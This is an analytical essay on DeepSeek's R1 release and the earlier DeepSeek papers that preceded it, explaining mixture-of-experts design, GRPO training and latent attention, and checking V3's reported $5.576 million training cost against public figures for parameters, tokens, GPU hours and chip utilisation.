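# DeepSeek-R1 and the Failure to Read an AI Developer's Progress from Outside

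## DeepSeek, the R1 release and the terms needed to follow it

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. On mathematics and programming tests it came close to OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models then on sale, at less than a twentieth of o1's price, and anyone could download it for free. On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI developers train on, lost about 17% of their value. Investors were reacting largely to a claim that DeepSeek had trained a model near the frontier for less than $6 million, which seemed to mean that the world would need far fewer chips.

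The cost claim was a month old by then. DeepSeek had published the figure, $5.576 million, in the introduction to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which came out on 26 December 2024 together with V3, the model that R1 builds on. The report was in English and free to read. The market seems to have taken a month to notice the figure, which also seems to have meant something different to people who first saw it in January than to those who had read it in December. DeepSeek had also left a good deal unpublished, and some of that was directly relevant to how informative the figure was.

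### The company and the dates

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, in eastern China. It started in 2023, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek V3 emerges as China's most powerful open-source language model to date*. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, funds the company, and the programmer Simon Willison described it in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base* as an arm of the fund. Liang Wenfeng leads DeepSeek and is listed as an author on its papers.

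Distance and language do not explain why so few people were watching. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek*, a piece for the newsletter ChinaTalk, report that even China's own AI community rarely mentioned the company before December 2024. The events that changed this fit into five weeks:

- 25 December 2024: DeepSeek uploaded V3 without an announcement or any documentation.
- 26 December 2024: DeepSeek (2024) announced V3 and published the technical report with the cost figure.
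- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, with a paper describing how it had trained the model.
- 24 to 27 January 2025: share prices moved, mostly in this window by the dating of the Bank of Italy economist Marco Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

Specialists had noticed the cost figure within hours. On 26 December Willison (2024), in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, called the training cost by far the most interesting detail in the report and compared it with that of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that had taken eleven times as much chip time. He also quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said people expected this level of capability to need a cluster of about 16,000 chips, whereas DeepSeek had used 2,048. The news drew little reaction outside these circles for a month. Stratechery's *The World Discovers DeepSeek* described the company as a big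 story in the technology industry since the holidays, which Wall Street began to take seriously only in the last week of January.

### How a developer makes a reasoning model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 96% of the chip time it reported for the model.

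In the reinforcement learning stage, the model tries answers and training adjusts it towards those that score well. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how this worked for R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1. The model wrote 16 attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, such as a competition mathematics question. A simple program scored each attempt for correctness and for keeping to the required format. Training then made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. This process was repeated with other problems over 10,400 training steps. This training included no worked examples of good reasoning, but the model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew steadily longer and came to include checking and backtracking.

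R1-Zero's output was awkward to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek went back to the pretrained base model and first trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on selected answers.

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model to the public with o1-preview in September 2024, but its o1 models showed users only the final answer. R1 also showed the steps. Dario Amodei, who runs the American competitor Anthropic, suspects in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this interface choice was one of the main reasons R1 attracted so much attention.

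DeepSeek released both V3 and R1 with open weights, meaning that anyone could download the trained parameters and run the models on their own machines. Outsiders can use open weights to count a model's parameters and test what it can do, but the weights do not include the training data or any record of how many experiments preceded the model.

Both models use a mixture of experts, a design that keeps most of the network idle at any moment. V3 has 671 billion parameters. Most of its layers contain 256 separate blocks of parameters, called "experts", plus one that every token passes through. For each token, the model picks 8 of the 256, so it uses only about 37 billion parameters. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, reports that training V3 takes about 250 billion arithmetic operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Llama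 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

### Counting the computing

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the computing that went into a model is usually measured in total FLOP. Developers pay for time on chips, so they often report GPU hours instead. A GPU hour is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) in use for one hour. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips provided 49,152 GPU hours a day.

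To get from one measure to the other, one needs the utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training run achieves. It always falls well short of 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The conversion is

GPU hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600).

If utilisation halves, the same training takes twice the GPU hours and costs twice as much. If a developer publishes the model's size, the amount of training text and the GPU hours, outsiders can also use the formula to calculate the implied utilisation and judge whether it is plausible.

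DeepSeek calculated the $5.576 million by multiplying the 2.788 million GPU hours it counted for V3 by $2, an assumed hourly rent for one chip. The figure is therefore a notional rental price for the final training run, which produced the released model. It is neither a bill that anybody paid nor a budget for the company.

### The chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip from the same Hopper generation. The United States had barred sales of the H100 to China, so Nvidia made the H800 to stay within the limits. When it appeared in March 2023, Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* cited an industry source who said the main change was to cut the speed at which chips exchange data by about half. Amodei notes that the United States barred H800 sales to China too in October 2023, and he thinks DeepSeek's H800s probably shipped before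 then. A third Hopper chip, the weaker H20, was still legal to sell to China when R1 came out.

Zhao and colleagues, who used the H800, report that links between chips in the same server run at 400 gigabytes per second, down from 900 on the H100. Nvidia also reduced the chip's speed at very high-precision (64-bit) arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for training language models. The H800 matches the H100 in the arithmetic used for AI training, so an hour on either chip provides about the same amount of raw computing.

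In the widely read *DeepSeek FAQ*, Thompson (2025) wrongly explained many of DeepSeek's innovations as ways round a "lack of memory bandwidth" in the H800. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, and Zhao and colleagues do not list it among the H800's reductions. The difference matters to anyone reasoning about DeepSeek from outside, because slow memory would hold back every chip, even one working alone, whereas slow links hurt only when chips have to exchange data, and engineers can arrange for them to exchange less. DeepSeek did this partly by limiting each token to experts in at most four servers, since a token whose eight experts sit in eight different servers has to cross the network eight times. It also set aside up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip solely for moving data.

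### What R1 could do in January 2025

In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) described R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1". Guo and colleagues report scores that mostly support this claim for mathematics and programming, but less so elsewhere. The table also includes V3, the ordinary chat model from the same base, to show how much R1's later training contributed.

| Test | Subject | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
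| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces (rating) | Programming contests | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

All rows except Codeforces give the percentage of correct answers. The o1 column holds OpenAI's own published results, because DeepSeek's staff had trouble reaching o1 from mainland China, so the two models were not tested under identical conditions. The research group Epoch AI counted eleven results with scores for both models and found o1 ahead on six. Its *What went into training DeepSeek R1* leans slightly towards o1 as the better model overall, because developers tend to publish the comparisons that flatter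 them. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, provided a less partial comparison. By 24 January, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model in the ranking corrected for differences in style.

R1 and o1 differed far more in price than in ability. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. Prices include profit margins, so this ratio does not measure how much more efficient DeepSeek was. Epoch AI's best guess was that most of the gap came from OpenAI's large margins and DeepSeek's very thin ones.

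### Unread, misread and undisclosed

People who misjudged DeepSeek in January 2025 could have gone wrong in three ways, and the remedy differs for each.

Some information was public but went unread. The clearest candidates are the V3 cost figure and most of the techniques behind R1, which DeepSeek had described in earlier papers. Amodei argues that V3 was the real innovation and should have made people take notice a month before they did, and he says Anthropic certainly noticed. He had reasons to play down R1's novelty, since he runs a rival company and was defending export controls, but the dates support him. Missing a fact counts as this kind of error only if someone with ordinary access could have stated it before 20 January. Outsiders could not have stated R1's own scores by then, so some of the surprise was a reasonable response to news.

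Other information was available, but people misread it. Many took the $5.576 million as the cost of developing R1, or compared it with the billions that American companies spend in a year. The figure covers only V3, and DeepSeek warned in the same paragraph that it left out earlier research and experiments.

DeepSeek disclosed the rest late or never. It did not publish its total stock of chips, the cost of its experiments or its training data. The January paper also did not give the cost of the reinforcement learning that turned the V3 base into R1. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, that figure, $294,000, appeared only in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version. Even a careful reader could not have found it in January, although an outsider could estimate it from details that DeepSeek had given.

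The categories can overlap. An investor who skipped the V3 report in December probably first saw its cost figure in a January headline about R1, without the report's statement of what the figure excluded.

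## What DeepSeek had published before R1

In 2024, the year before it released R1, DeepSeek published papers on the model's design, the reinforcement learning method, the computing cluster and the base model. A careful reader of the early papers could have inferred that DeepSeek trained good models cheaply, but the first public sign of a reasoning model came only in November.

### January 2024: scaling rules and smaller experts

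The first of these papers, *DeepSeek LLM*, dealt with a budgeting problem. A developer with a fixed amount of computing can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Mohanty (2025), in *The DeepSeek Series*, explains that DeepSeek wrote the budget as

C = M × D,

where C is the total FLOP, M is the FLOP the model needs per token and D is the number of tokens. For a fixed C, doubling M halves D. DeepSeek fitted curves that predict good training settings as C grows, and found that cleaner text tips the balance towards a larger model. It then trained models with 7 billion and 67 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of Chinese and English.

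The larger model beat Meta's Llama 2 70B on mathematics and code, but Llama 2 was six months old, so this hardly put DeepSeek at the frontier. The curves were probably a better sign of DeepSeek's progress, since a developer that can plan a large run from small ones wastes less computing on failed large runs.

In the same month, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, described the mixture-of-experts design that V2, V3 and R1 all use. Earlier mixtures often had only 8 or 16 large experts per layer, and a router sent each token to one or two of them. Dai and colleagues saw two weaknesses in these earlier mixtures. Each expert has to handle tokens on unrelated subjects because there are so few experts, and several experts learn the same things because tokens on different subjects need some of the same knowledge.

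To relieve the crowding, they cut the experts into smaller ones. Take a layer with 16 experts, of which each token uses 2. If each expert is split into four smaller ones, the layer has 64, and a token can use 8 of them for the same amount of arithmetic. The number of possible combinations rises from 120 to 4,426,165,368, so the router can match experts to tokens much more precisely. V3 later selected 8 experts from 256 for each token, which allows about 410 trillion combinations, ignoring the limit on how many servers a token may visit.

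To reduce duplicated knowledge among the experts, DeepSeek set aside shared experts that process every token and had the router choose correspondingly fewer of the others. The shared experts can hold common knowledge, so the others can specialise.

Dai and colleagues trained a 16-billion-parameter model of this kind on the same amount of text as DeepSeek's conventional 7-billion-parameter model, and it performed about as well with roughly 40% of the computation. A preliminary 145-billion-parameter model matched the conventional 67-billion-parameter one with 28.5% of the computation, or perhaps as little as 18.2%. A reader in January 2024 could therefore have guessed that DeepSeek's next large model would need a third or less of the computation of a conventional model of similar quality.

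Chip time was harder to estimate because, as Epoch AI points out, communication between experts makes mixture-of-experts models run less efficiently than the arithmetic suggests. But the paper named the chips, A100s and H800s, so DeepSeek's use of H800s was public a year before R1.

### February 2024: reinforcement learning without a critic

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. Much of their work went into finding text to train it on. They trained a simple classifier to recognise mathematical web pages and ran it over Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then labelled more pages by hand on the sites where the classifier had found many, and trained it again. After four rounds they had 35.5 million pages, or 120 billion tokens. Before any reinforcement learning, the model scored 36.2% on MATH, a collection of competition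 problems, while Google's Minerva, 77 times its size, scored 33.6%. This suggested that DeepSeek was good at selecting data as well as designing models.

The paper also introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method that later trained R1. Any reinforcement learning of this kind needs a baseline, because a correct answer to a hard problem is more worth learning from than one to an easy problem, where nearly every attempt is correct.

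The usual method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second model, the critic, which predicts how well an attempt will turn out. The critic is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computing. Long reasoning also makes outcomes harder to predict, since a model may write something wrong and correct it much later.

GRPO drops the critic and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. The advantage of attempt i is

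A_i = (r_i − mean of r_1 … r_G) ÷ (standard deviation of r_1 … r_G),

where r_i is the attempt's reward and G is the number of attempts.

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 47. The model makes four attempts, and each can earn one point for a correct answer and one for using the required format.

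| Attempt | Answer | Correctness | Format | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| 2 | 53 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 46 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 53 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The average reward is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. Training makes the text of attempt 1 more likely and the text of attempt 4 less likely. Attempts 2 and 3 are wrong, but their rewards equal the group's average, so they have no such effect. The credit is fairly crude, because every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, even any detours in a solution that ended well. GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain from changing an attempt's probability, and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

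Once the model has learned the format, every attempt earns that point, so it cancels out. GRPO adjusts the model most strongly in response to rare successes and rare failures. If only one of 16 attempts at a hard problem succeeds, that success gets an advantage of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. If 15 succeed, each success gets +0.26 and the one failure gets −3.87.

If all 16 attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. For this reason, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a later paper, keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

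GRPO's main benefit was that it saved computation. DeepSeek later compared it with PPO on mathematics problems in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the R1 paper. PPO did much worse than GRPO at a common default setting but nearly matched it after careful tuning.

The gains reported in February 2024 also looked modest. Shao and colleagues used GRPO to raise their model's MATH score from 46.8% to 51.7%, making it the first open model to pass 50% without outside tools or voting over many answers. A gain of about five points gave readers little reason to expect the same method to improve V3 as much as it did.

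### May 2024: V2 and a smaller cache

DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) date it correctly in *DeepSeek Debates*, while Epoch AI and Mohanty put it in June. V2 had 236 billion parameters and used 21 billion of them per token. DeepSeek trained it on 8.1 trillion tokens. The model combined the DeepSeekMoE design with a new technique, multi-head latent attention.

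A language model generates text using a mechanism called attention, which draws on information from earlier tokens. For each token, the model computes a key, which is used to calculate how relevant that token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the content passed on to them. It does this in many parallel heads, each with its own keys and values. The model stores them all in memory, in the key-value cache, to avoid recomputing them for every new token. This cache grows with the length of the text and limits how many users a chip can serve at once.

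Latent attention makes the cache smaller in three steps:

1. The model multiplies each token's internal vector h by a matrix to get a much shorter vector, c = W_down h.
2. It stores only c, plus a small extra key that records the token's position.
3. When it needs the keys and values, it rebuilds them for all heads from c, with k = W_K c and v = W_V c.

The model saves memory but needs extra arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that attention in V3 takes about as much arithmetic as the rest of the model once the text reaches around 5,000 tokens, compared with around 50,000 in Llama 3 70B.

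V2 became known for cutting the cache by 93.3%. In the V2 paper's abstract, that reduction is relative to DeepSeek 67B, the company's earlier model, although Patel and colleagues describe it as a saving "versus standard attention". V2 and DeepSeek 67B differ in more than their attention, so the figure does not isolate what latent attention contributes. The V2 paper also reports tests in which latent attention outperformed other ways of shrinking the cache, though Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust the results.

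Mohanty lists several refinements that he thinks DeepSeek made to latent attention for V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, however, describes the mechanism as V2's, and the one difference from V2 that it names is a change in how work is balanced between experts. If the report is right, readers had essentially all of V3's attention mechanism in May.

A small cache is especially useful for a reasoning model, whose outputs are long. It also makes reinforcement learning cheaper, because the model must generate every attempt in full. But OpenAI did not show o1-preview until September, so a reader in May would have seen latent attention mainly as a way to serve long documents and many users at low cost.

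### August 2024: the cluster

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) described a cluster from 2021 with 10,000 A100s, the Nvidia generation before Hopper. The cluster used a cheaper version of the chip that plugs into ordinary servers, and it delivered about 83% of the performance of Nvidia's own DGX servers at about 60% of the price.

DeepSeek also saved money on the network by dividing the cluster into two zones and scheduling jobs so that very little traffic crossed between them. This design needed 122 switches, compared with 1,320 for a comparable DGX cluster. By DeepSeek's figures, the whole system cost about half as much.

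The cheaper chips had slower connections, and An and colleagues made up for this with their own communication software. DeepSeek's engineers therefore had experience with the kind of problem the H800's slower links would cause. The paper also outlined a next cluster for training mixture-of-experts language models, which made the company's plans fairly clear.

An and colleagues thought that AI researchers need a cluster of at least tens of thousands of chips, because they often train several models at once. Anyone who had read this in August had good reason to doubt that DeepSeek had only the 2,048 chips mentioned in the V3 report.

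### November and December 2024: R1-Lite-Preview and V3

On 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI showed o1-preview, DeepSeek put a reasoning model called R1-Lite-Preview on its chat website. This was the most direct sign of R1 that DeepSeek had published so far. DeepSeek claimed that the model performed at the level of o1-preview on the AIME and MATH tests, and promised to release open models later. It published no paper or weights with the model, so outsiders could try it but could not tell how large it was or how DeepSeek had trained it.

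V3 followed on 26 December with three further techniques.

**8-bit training.** Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's large matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory and let Hopper chips calculate about twice as fast. But 8 bits can represent only 256 different values. If one scale covers a large table of numbers, a single very large entry makes the scale so coarse that small entries round to zero. DeepSeek therefore used a separate scale for each block of numbers, either 128 in a row or a 128-by-128 square, so a large entry reduces precision only in its own block. Rounding errors also build up when a chip adds many products together, so DeepSeek regularly moved the running totals into 32-bit numbers.

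DeepSeek described V3 as the first demonstration that 8-bit training works for an extremely large model. According to Patel and colleagues, leading American developers had already been training this way for some time. Both claims can be true if the American developers did not publish their work.

**Multi-token prediction.** In ordinary pretraining, the model predicts only the next token. DeepSeek added a component that predicts further ahead, which gives the model more practice on the same text, and found that this improved test scores. After training, developers can remove the component or use it to speed up text generation. The component guesses a token in advance and the main model checks it, so a correct guess saves a step. DeepSeek later used this method to generate attempts faster when it trained R1.

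**Load balancing.** If the router favours a few experts, the others learn little and their chips sit idle. In DeepSeekMoE, Dai and colleagues had discouraged this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at its main task. For V3, DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only whether the router chooses it. After each training step, the algorithm lowers the bonus for overused experts and raises it for underused ones.

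The V3 report, published on 26 December, also mentions R1 by name, almost four weeks before R1's release. DeepSeek explains in the introduction that during V3's later training "we distill the reasoning capability from the DeepSeek-R1 series of models", meaning that it trained V3's chat version on the outputs of an internal reasoning model. The report lists this among its main contributions and devotes a section to it. Readers could therefore have known that an R1 series existed and that DeepSeek thought it good enough to help train its best chat model.

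### R1-Zero and its base model

By January, DeepSeek had only the result of applying GRPO to V3's base model left to publish. R1-Zero scored 71.0% on AIME 2024 in the January preprint and 77.9% in the revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper. Longer training may explain the difference. Epoch AI inferred from the preprint's figures that training had taken about 8,000 steps. The run in the revised paper continued for 2,400 more, with a clear jump at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

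V3's pretraining text could have included discussions of the 2024 problems, so part of the score might reflect memory. DeepSeek also tested the finished R1 on the 2025 competition, whose problems came out after its training. R1 still solved 75% of them, against 80% for o1. Memorisation therefore cannot explain much of R1's ability, and it probably doesn't explain much of R1-Zero's either.

A strong base model made this possible because GRPO learns only from questions that the model sometimes gets right. If a model solves a problem with probability p, all 16 attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^16. At R1-Zero's starting accuracy of 15.6%, the chance that all 16 fail is about 7%, so nearly every question would give the model something to learn from. For a model that succeeds 1% of the time, that chance is about 85%, and most of the computing would be wasted. Real problems vary in difficulty,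 so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they show why Epoch AI considers getting a good, cheap and fast base model most of the difficulty.

DeepSeek's own experiments support the same conclusion. The company first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their answers grew longer, these models tended to repeat themselves. Larger models did improve, including one about the size of V2.

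DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen team for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, far below R1-Zero. Size is not the only factor, though. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% after similar training, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary chat version. DeepSeek thinks the large amount of mathematics and code in V3's pretraining text helped it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

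Before January, outsiders also could not have known how simple the training method would be. Checking final answers turned out to be enough for mathematics and code. DeepSeek reported that it had also tried scoring individual steps of reasoning and searching through possible continuations, as game-playing programs do, but that neither worked well enough for training at scale.

Some people missed this even after reading the paper. Eleven days after the release, Patel and colleagues attributed R1's reasoning to fine-tuning on synthetic examples, but R1-Zero had learned to reason without any such examples.

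### Early observers

Some people had been watching DeepSeek well before R1. Patel and colleagues of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in January 2025 that they had been discussing the company for months while the American public had not cared. Angelo Calvello, an investment consultant, collected other examples in an opinion piece for Institutional Investor.

In mid-2024, Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg wrote that DeepSeek Coder V2, a programming model, had impressed much of the world's technology community. She also reported that its developers claimed it beat competitors on common tests at a fraction of the cost. At about the same time, Andrew Carr, chief scientist of the animation company Cartwheel, told the Financial Times that a DeepSeek model had a "very unique" architecture that let it perform about as well as Llama 3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku for less money. Open-source developers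 had also noticed DeepSeek, and one Reddit user wrote in June that it had one of the best open coding models and that they had used its models almost since the first release.

These observers were right that DeepSeek was cheap and good at programming. At least in the passages Calvello quotes, they did not predict a reasoning model, and they could hardly have been expected to before OpenAI had shown one. Calvello also credits an obscure blog with predicting DeepSeek's abilities. The lines he quotes describe DeepSeek as a "game-changer" with "advanced reasoning capabilities", but I would be wary of counting this as a forecast, because people write that about almost any AI company.

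### What the author lists showed

DeepSeek's papers also showed who worked there. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined the 223 people credited on five papers, from *DeepSeek LLM* to R1. They found affiliations for 201 of them, of whom 111 had studied and worked only at Chinese institutions and 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point.

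DeepSeek's researchers also look roughly comparable to the people listed on OpenAI's o1 system card by the study's citation measures, which challenges the popular idea that DeepSeek's team was mostly inexperienced. The median DeepSeek researcher had an h-index of 7, meaning seven papers with at least seven citations each, against 6 for the OpenAI group. The OpenAI group had more citations at the median, 338 against 249.

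The career data may contain errors, because Zegart and Johnston took them from OpenAlex, an online catalogue of research in which some profiles seem to combine different people with the same name. For example, the profiles place DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka in 2025, and show Liang Wenfeng moving back and forth between China and the United States. The study also treats the five papers as everything DeepSeek had openly published, but it omits DeepSeekMoE, DeepSeekMath and the Fire-Flyer paper.

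The author lists alone support a firmer finding, that 31 people contributed to all five papers. The reinforcement learning work also shared people. Peiyi Wang, who worked on DeepSeekMath as an intern, and Daya Guo, another of its authors, contributed equally to creating R1-Zero. By December an outsider could have seen from four of the five lists that many of the same people were working on one model after another. This was modest evidence that DeepSeek could combine its separate techniques, but the study that compiled it did not appear until April 2025.

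### Could people have seen R1 coming?

Until o1 came out in September 2024, DeepSeek's papers supported only the forecast that the company would keep making strong models at unusually low cost. Readers had little reason to expect a model like R1, because there was not yet an o1 for it to match. Calvello argues that R1 "should not have caught anybody off guard", since DeepSeek had published more than ten papers before it, but this expects too much of observers for most of that year.

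The argument is much stronger for the last week of December. By then, a reader who combined R1-Lite-Preview, the published GRPO method, V3's open weights and the V3 report's remark about an R1 series could reasonably have expected an open reasoning model from DeepSeek within months. The reader would still have had to guess its scores, price and release date.

Even this was harder at the time than it looks now, because an observer in December did not know which company's papers would matter. Several other companies gave similar signs. Alibaba's Qwen team had released the weights of a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, in November, and it scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 according to DeepSeek's own table. Google released a reasoning model in December that Patel and colleagues consider about as good as R1. Meta and Mistral were also publishing open weights, and An and colleagues mention that ByteDance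 had a cluster of more than 10,000 chips. Before V3 came out, Alibaba arguably looked more likely than DeepSeek to release an open model at o1's level, since it had already released the weights of a reasoning model and DeepSeek had only promised to.

A fair test of foresight would use predictions that people wrote down before 20 January. DeepSeek came close to making one in November, when it promised open models from a line it already rated level with o1-preview. But it gave no date, and o1-preview was weaker than the full o1. OpenAI released the full o1 in December, so matching it had been a public target for only about six weeks when R1 appeared.

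V3 was the best reason to pick DeepSeek over Alibaba. DeepSeek's experiment with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model suggests that Alibaba could not have reached R1's level by applying the same method to that model, whereas V3 was a strong enough base. V3's quality was public from 26 December, 25 days before R1's release. But outsiders did not yet have the experiments showing how much the base model mattered, so even someone who had read everything available would have needed some luck to be confident in that choice.

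## Checking the reported training cost from public figures

Checking V3's reported training cost took only arithmetic, though predicting R1 in December would have taken some luck. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the size of the model, the amount of training text and the chip time. If only one of these numbers were badly wrong, it would be inconsistent with the other two.

### The V3 run

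By a common rule of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for every token. Running the model forwards takes 2 of these, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find out how to adjust the parameter takes the other 4. Only V3's 37 billion active parameters count, because the rest sit idle for any given token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million H800 hours for pretraining. Epoch AI took the chip's peak speed to be 1.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, which gives a utilisation of

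3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (2.664 million × 3,600 × 1.5 × 10^15) = 0.23.

After pretraining, DeepSeek used 119,000 GPU hours to train V3 to handle longer texts and 5,000 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Including pretraining, the total was 2.788 million GPU hours, which comes to $5.576 million at $2 an hour.

Outsiders can verify the model's size from the open weights. Epoch AI multiplied out the dimensions in V3's configuration file and found 653 billion parameters in the selectable experts alone, which fits the stated total of 671 billion. The same dimensions give about 23 billion parameters for the nine experts that process each token, and attention and a few other parts can plausibly account for the rest of the 37 billion. But nobody can determine the number of training tokens or GPU hours from the weights, so outsiders had to rely on DeepSeek's figures for both.

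DeepSeek assumed a price of $2 an hour per chip, which is reasonable. Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, estimates that owning a chip costs about $10,000 a year, or $1.14 an hour, and that running costs may add another 50% to 100%, for a total of $1.71 to $2.28 an hour.

### Why so much of the chips' speed went unused

A utilisation as low as 23% counts against the idea that DeepSeek understated its chip time, because cutting the reported hours would have made the implied utilisation too high. Epoch AI was puzzled instead by how expensive the run had been, and looked for an explanation in the traffic between chips.

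DeepSeek spread V3's experts over groups of 64 chips. Whenever a token reaches a layer with experts, the cluster has to send its internal vector of 7,168 numbers to eight of them, and V3 has 58 such layers. At 2 bytes per number, the traffic for the whole run is

2 × 7,168 × 8 × 58 × 14.8 trillion ≈ 10^20 bytes.

Epoch AI pessimistically assumed that all of this data crosses the network between servers, which can deliver about 50 gigabytes per second to each chip. The 2,048 chips would then need 11 days and 7 hours just to send the data to the experts. The experts' results also have to travel back, and the whole exchange happens again when training works backwards through the model. Altogether, the traffic could easily take longer than the roughly 55 days of pretraining.

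DeepSeek reduced this traffic by sending the outgoing vectors as 8-bit numbers and limiting each token to four servers. Each measure halves Epoch AI's figure, so the outward trip needs less than three days of network time. DeepSeek also scheduled the work so that the chips kept calculating while data was in transit. The V3 report still puts the ratio of computation to communication at about 1:1 without this overlap, so the traffic was a serious problem even after the engineers had reduced it.

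The V3 report describes the overlap as nearly complete. If so, waiting for data cannot explain all of the lost speed, and the rest probably has more ordinary causes. DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's processing units, or 15% of the total, for moving data. It also kept attention and some other operations in 16-bit numbers, which the chip handles at half the 8-bit speed. In timings that Zhao and colleagues published later, a training step took 19.9 seconds, and chips sat idle for about 2 of those seconds while waiting for work from other chips.

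The 23% figure depends on which peak speed is used. Epoch AI assumed that DeepSeek had the version of the H800 that plugs into an ordinary server slot. The V3 report describes eight chips per server joined by NVLink and NVSwitch, Nvidia's own connections, which points to the faster version. *Revealing the Challenges of Attention-FFN Disaggregation for Modern MoE Models* (2026) lists the H800's 8-bit peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second, which lowers utilisation to 17%. Zhao and colleagues report 39% for the same model on the same number of chips because they divide by the 16-bit peak and count slightly more arithmetic per token.

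| Arithmetic counted | Peak speed, trillion operations per second | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 222 billion FLOP per token (Epoch AI) | 1,500 (8-bit) | 23% |
| 222 billion FLOP per token | 1,979 (8-bit) | 17% |
| 250 billion FLOP per token | 1,979 (8-bit) | 19% |
| 250 billion FLOP per token (Zhao and colleagues) | 989 (16-bit) | 39% |

All four rows describe essentially the same speed. Anyone comparing V3 with another model's published utilisation has to check which peak the other developer used. Otherwise, DeepSeek can look twice or half as efficient as it was.

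### Comparisons with other developers

A reader in December could have checked the reported cost without knowing the chips' peak speed by comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B. By Willison's figures, Meta's model took 30.84 million GPU hours to train on about 15 trillion tokens, eleven times as many hours as V3. Llama also has eleven times as many active parameters, 405 billion against 37 billion. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives about 330 trillion useful operations per second for each of Meta's chips and about 340 trillion for each of DeepSeek's during pretraining.

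DeepSeek therefore claimed hardly any more work per chip than Meta, although its 8-bit arithmetic should have been up to twice as fast. Nearly all of the difference in cost comes from the number of active parameters, a figure anyone could confirm by downloading the model. I think this is the most useful check, because it needs only a division and data that were public on 26 December.

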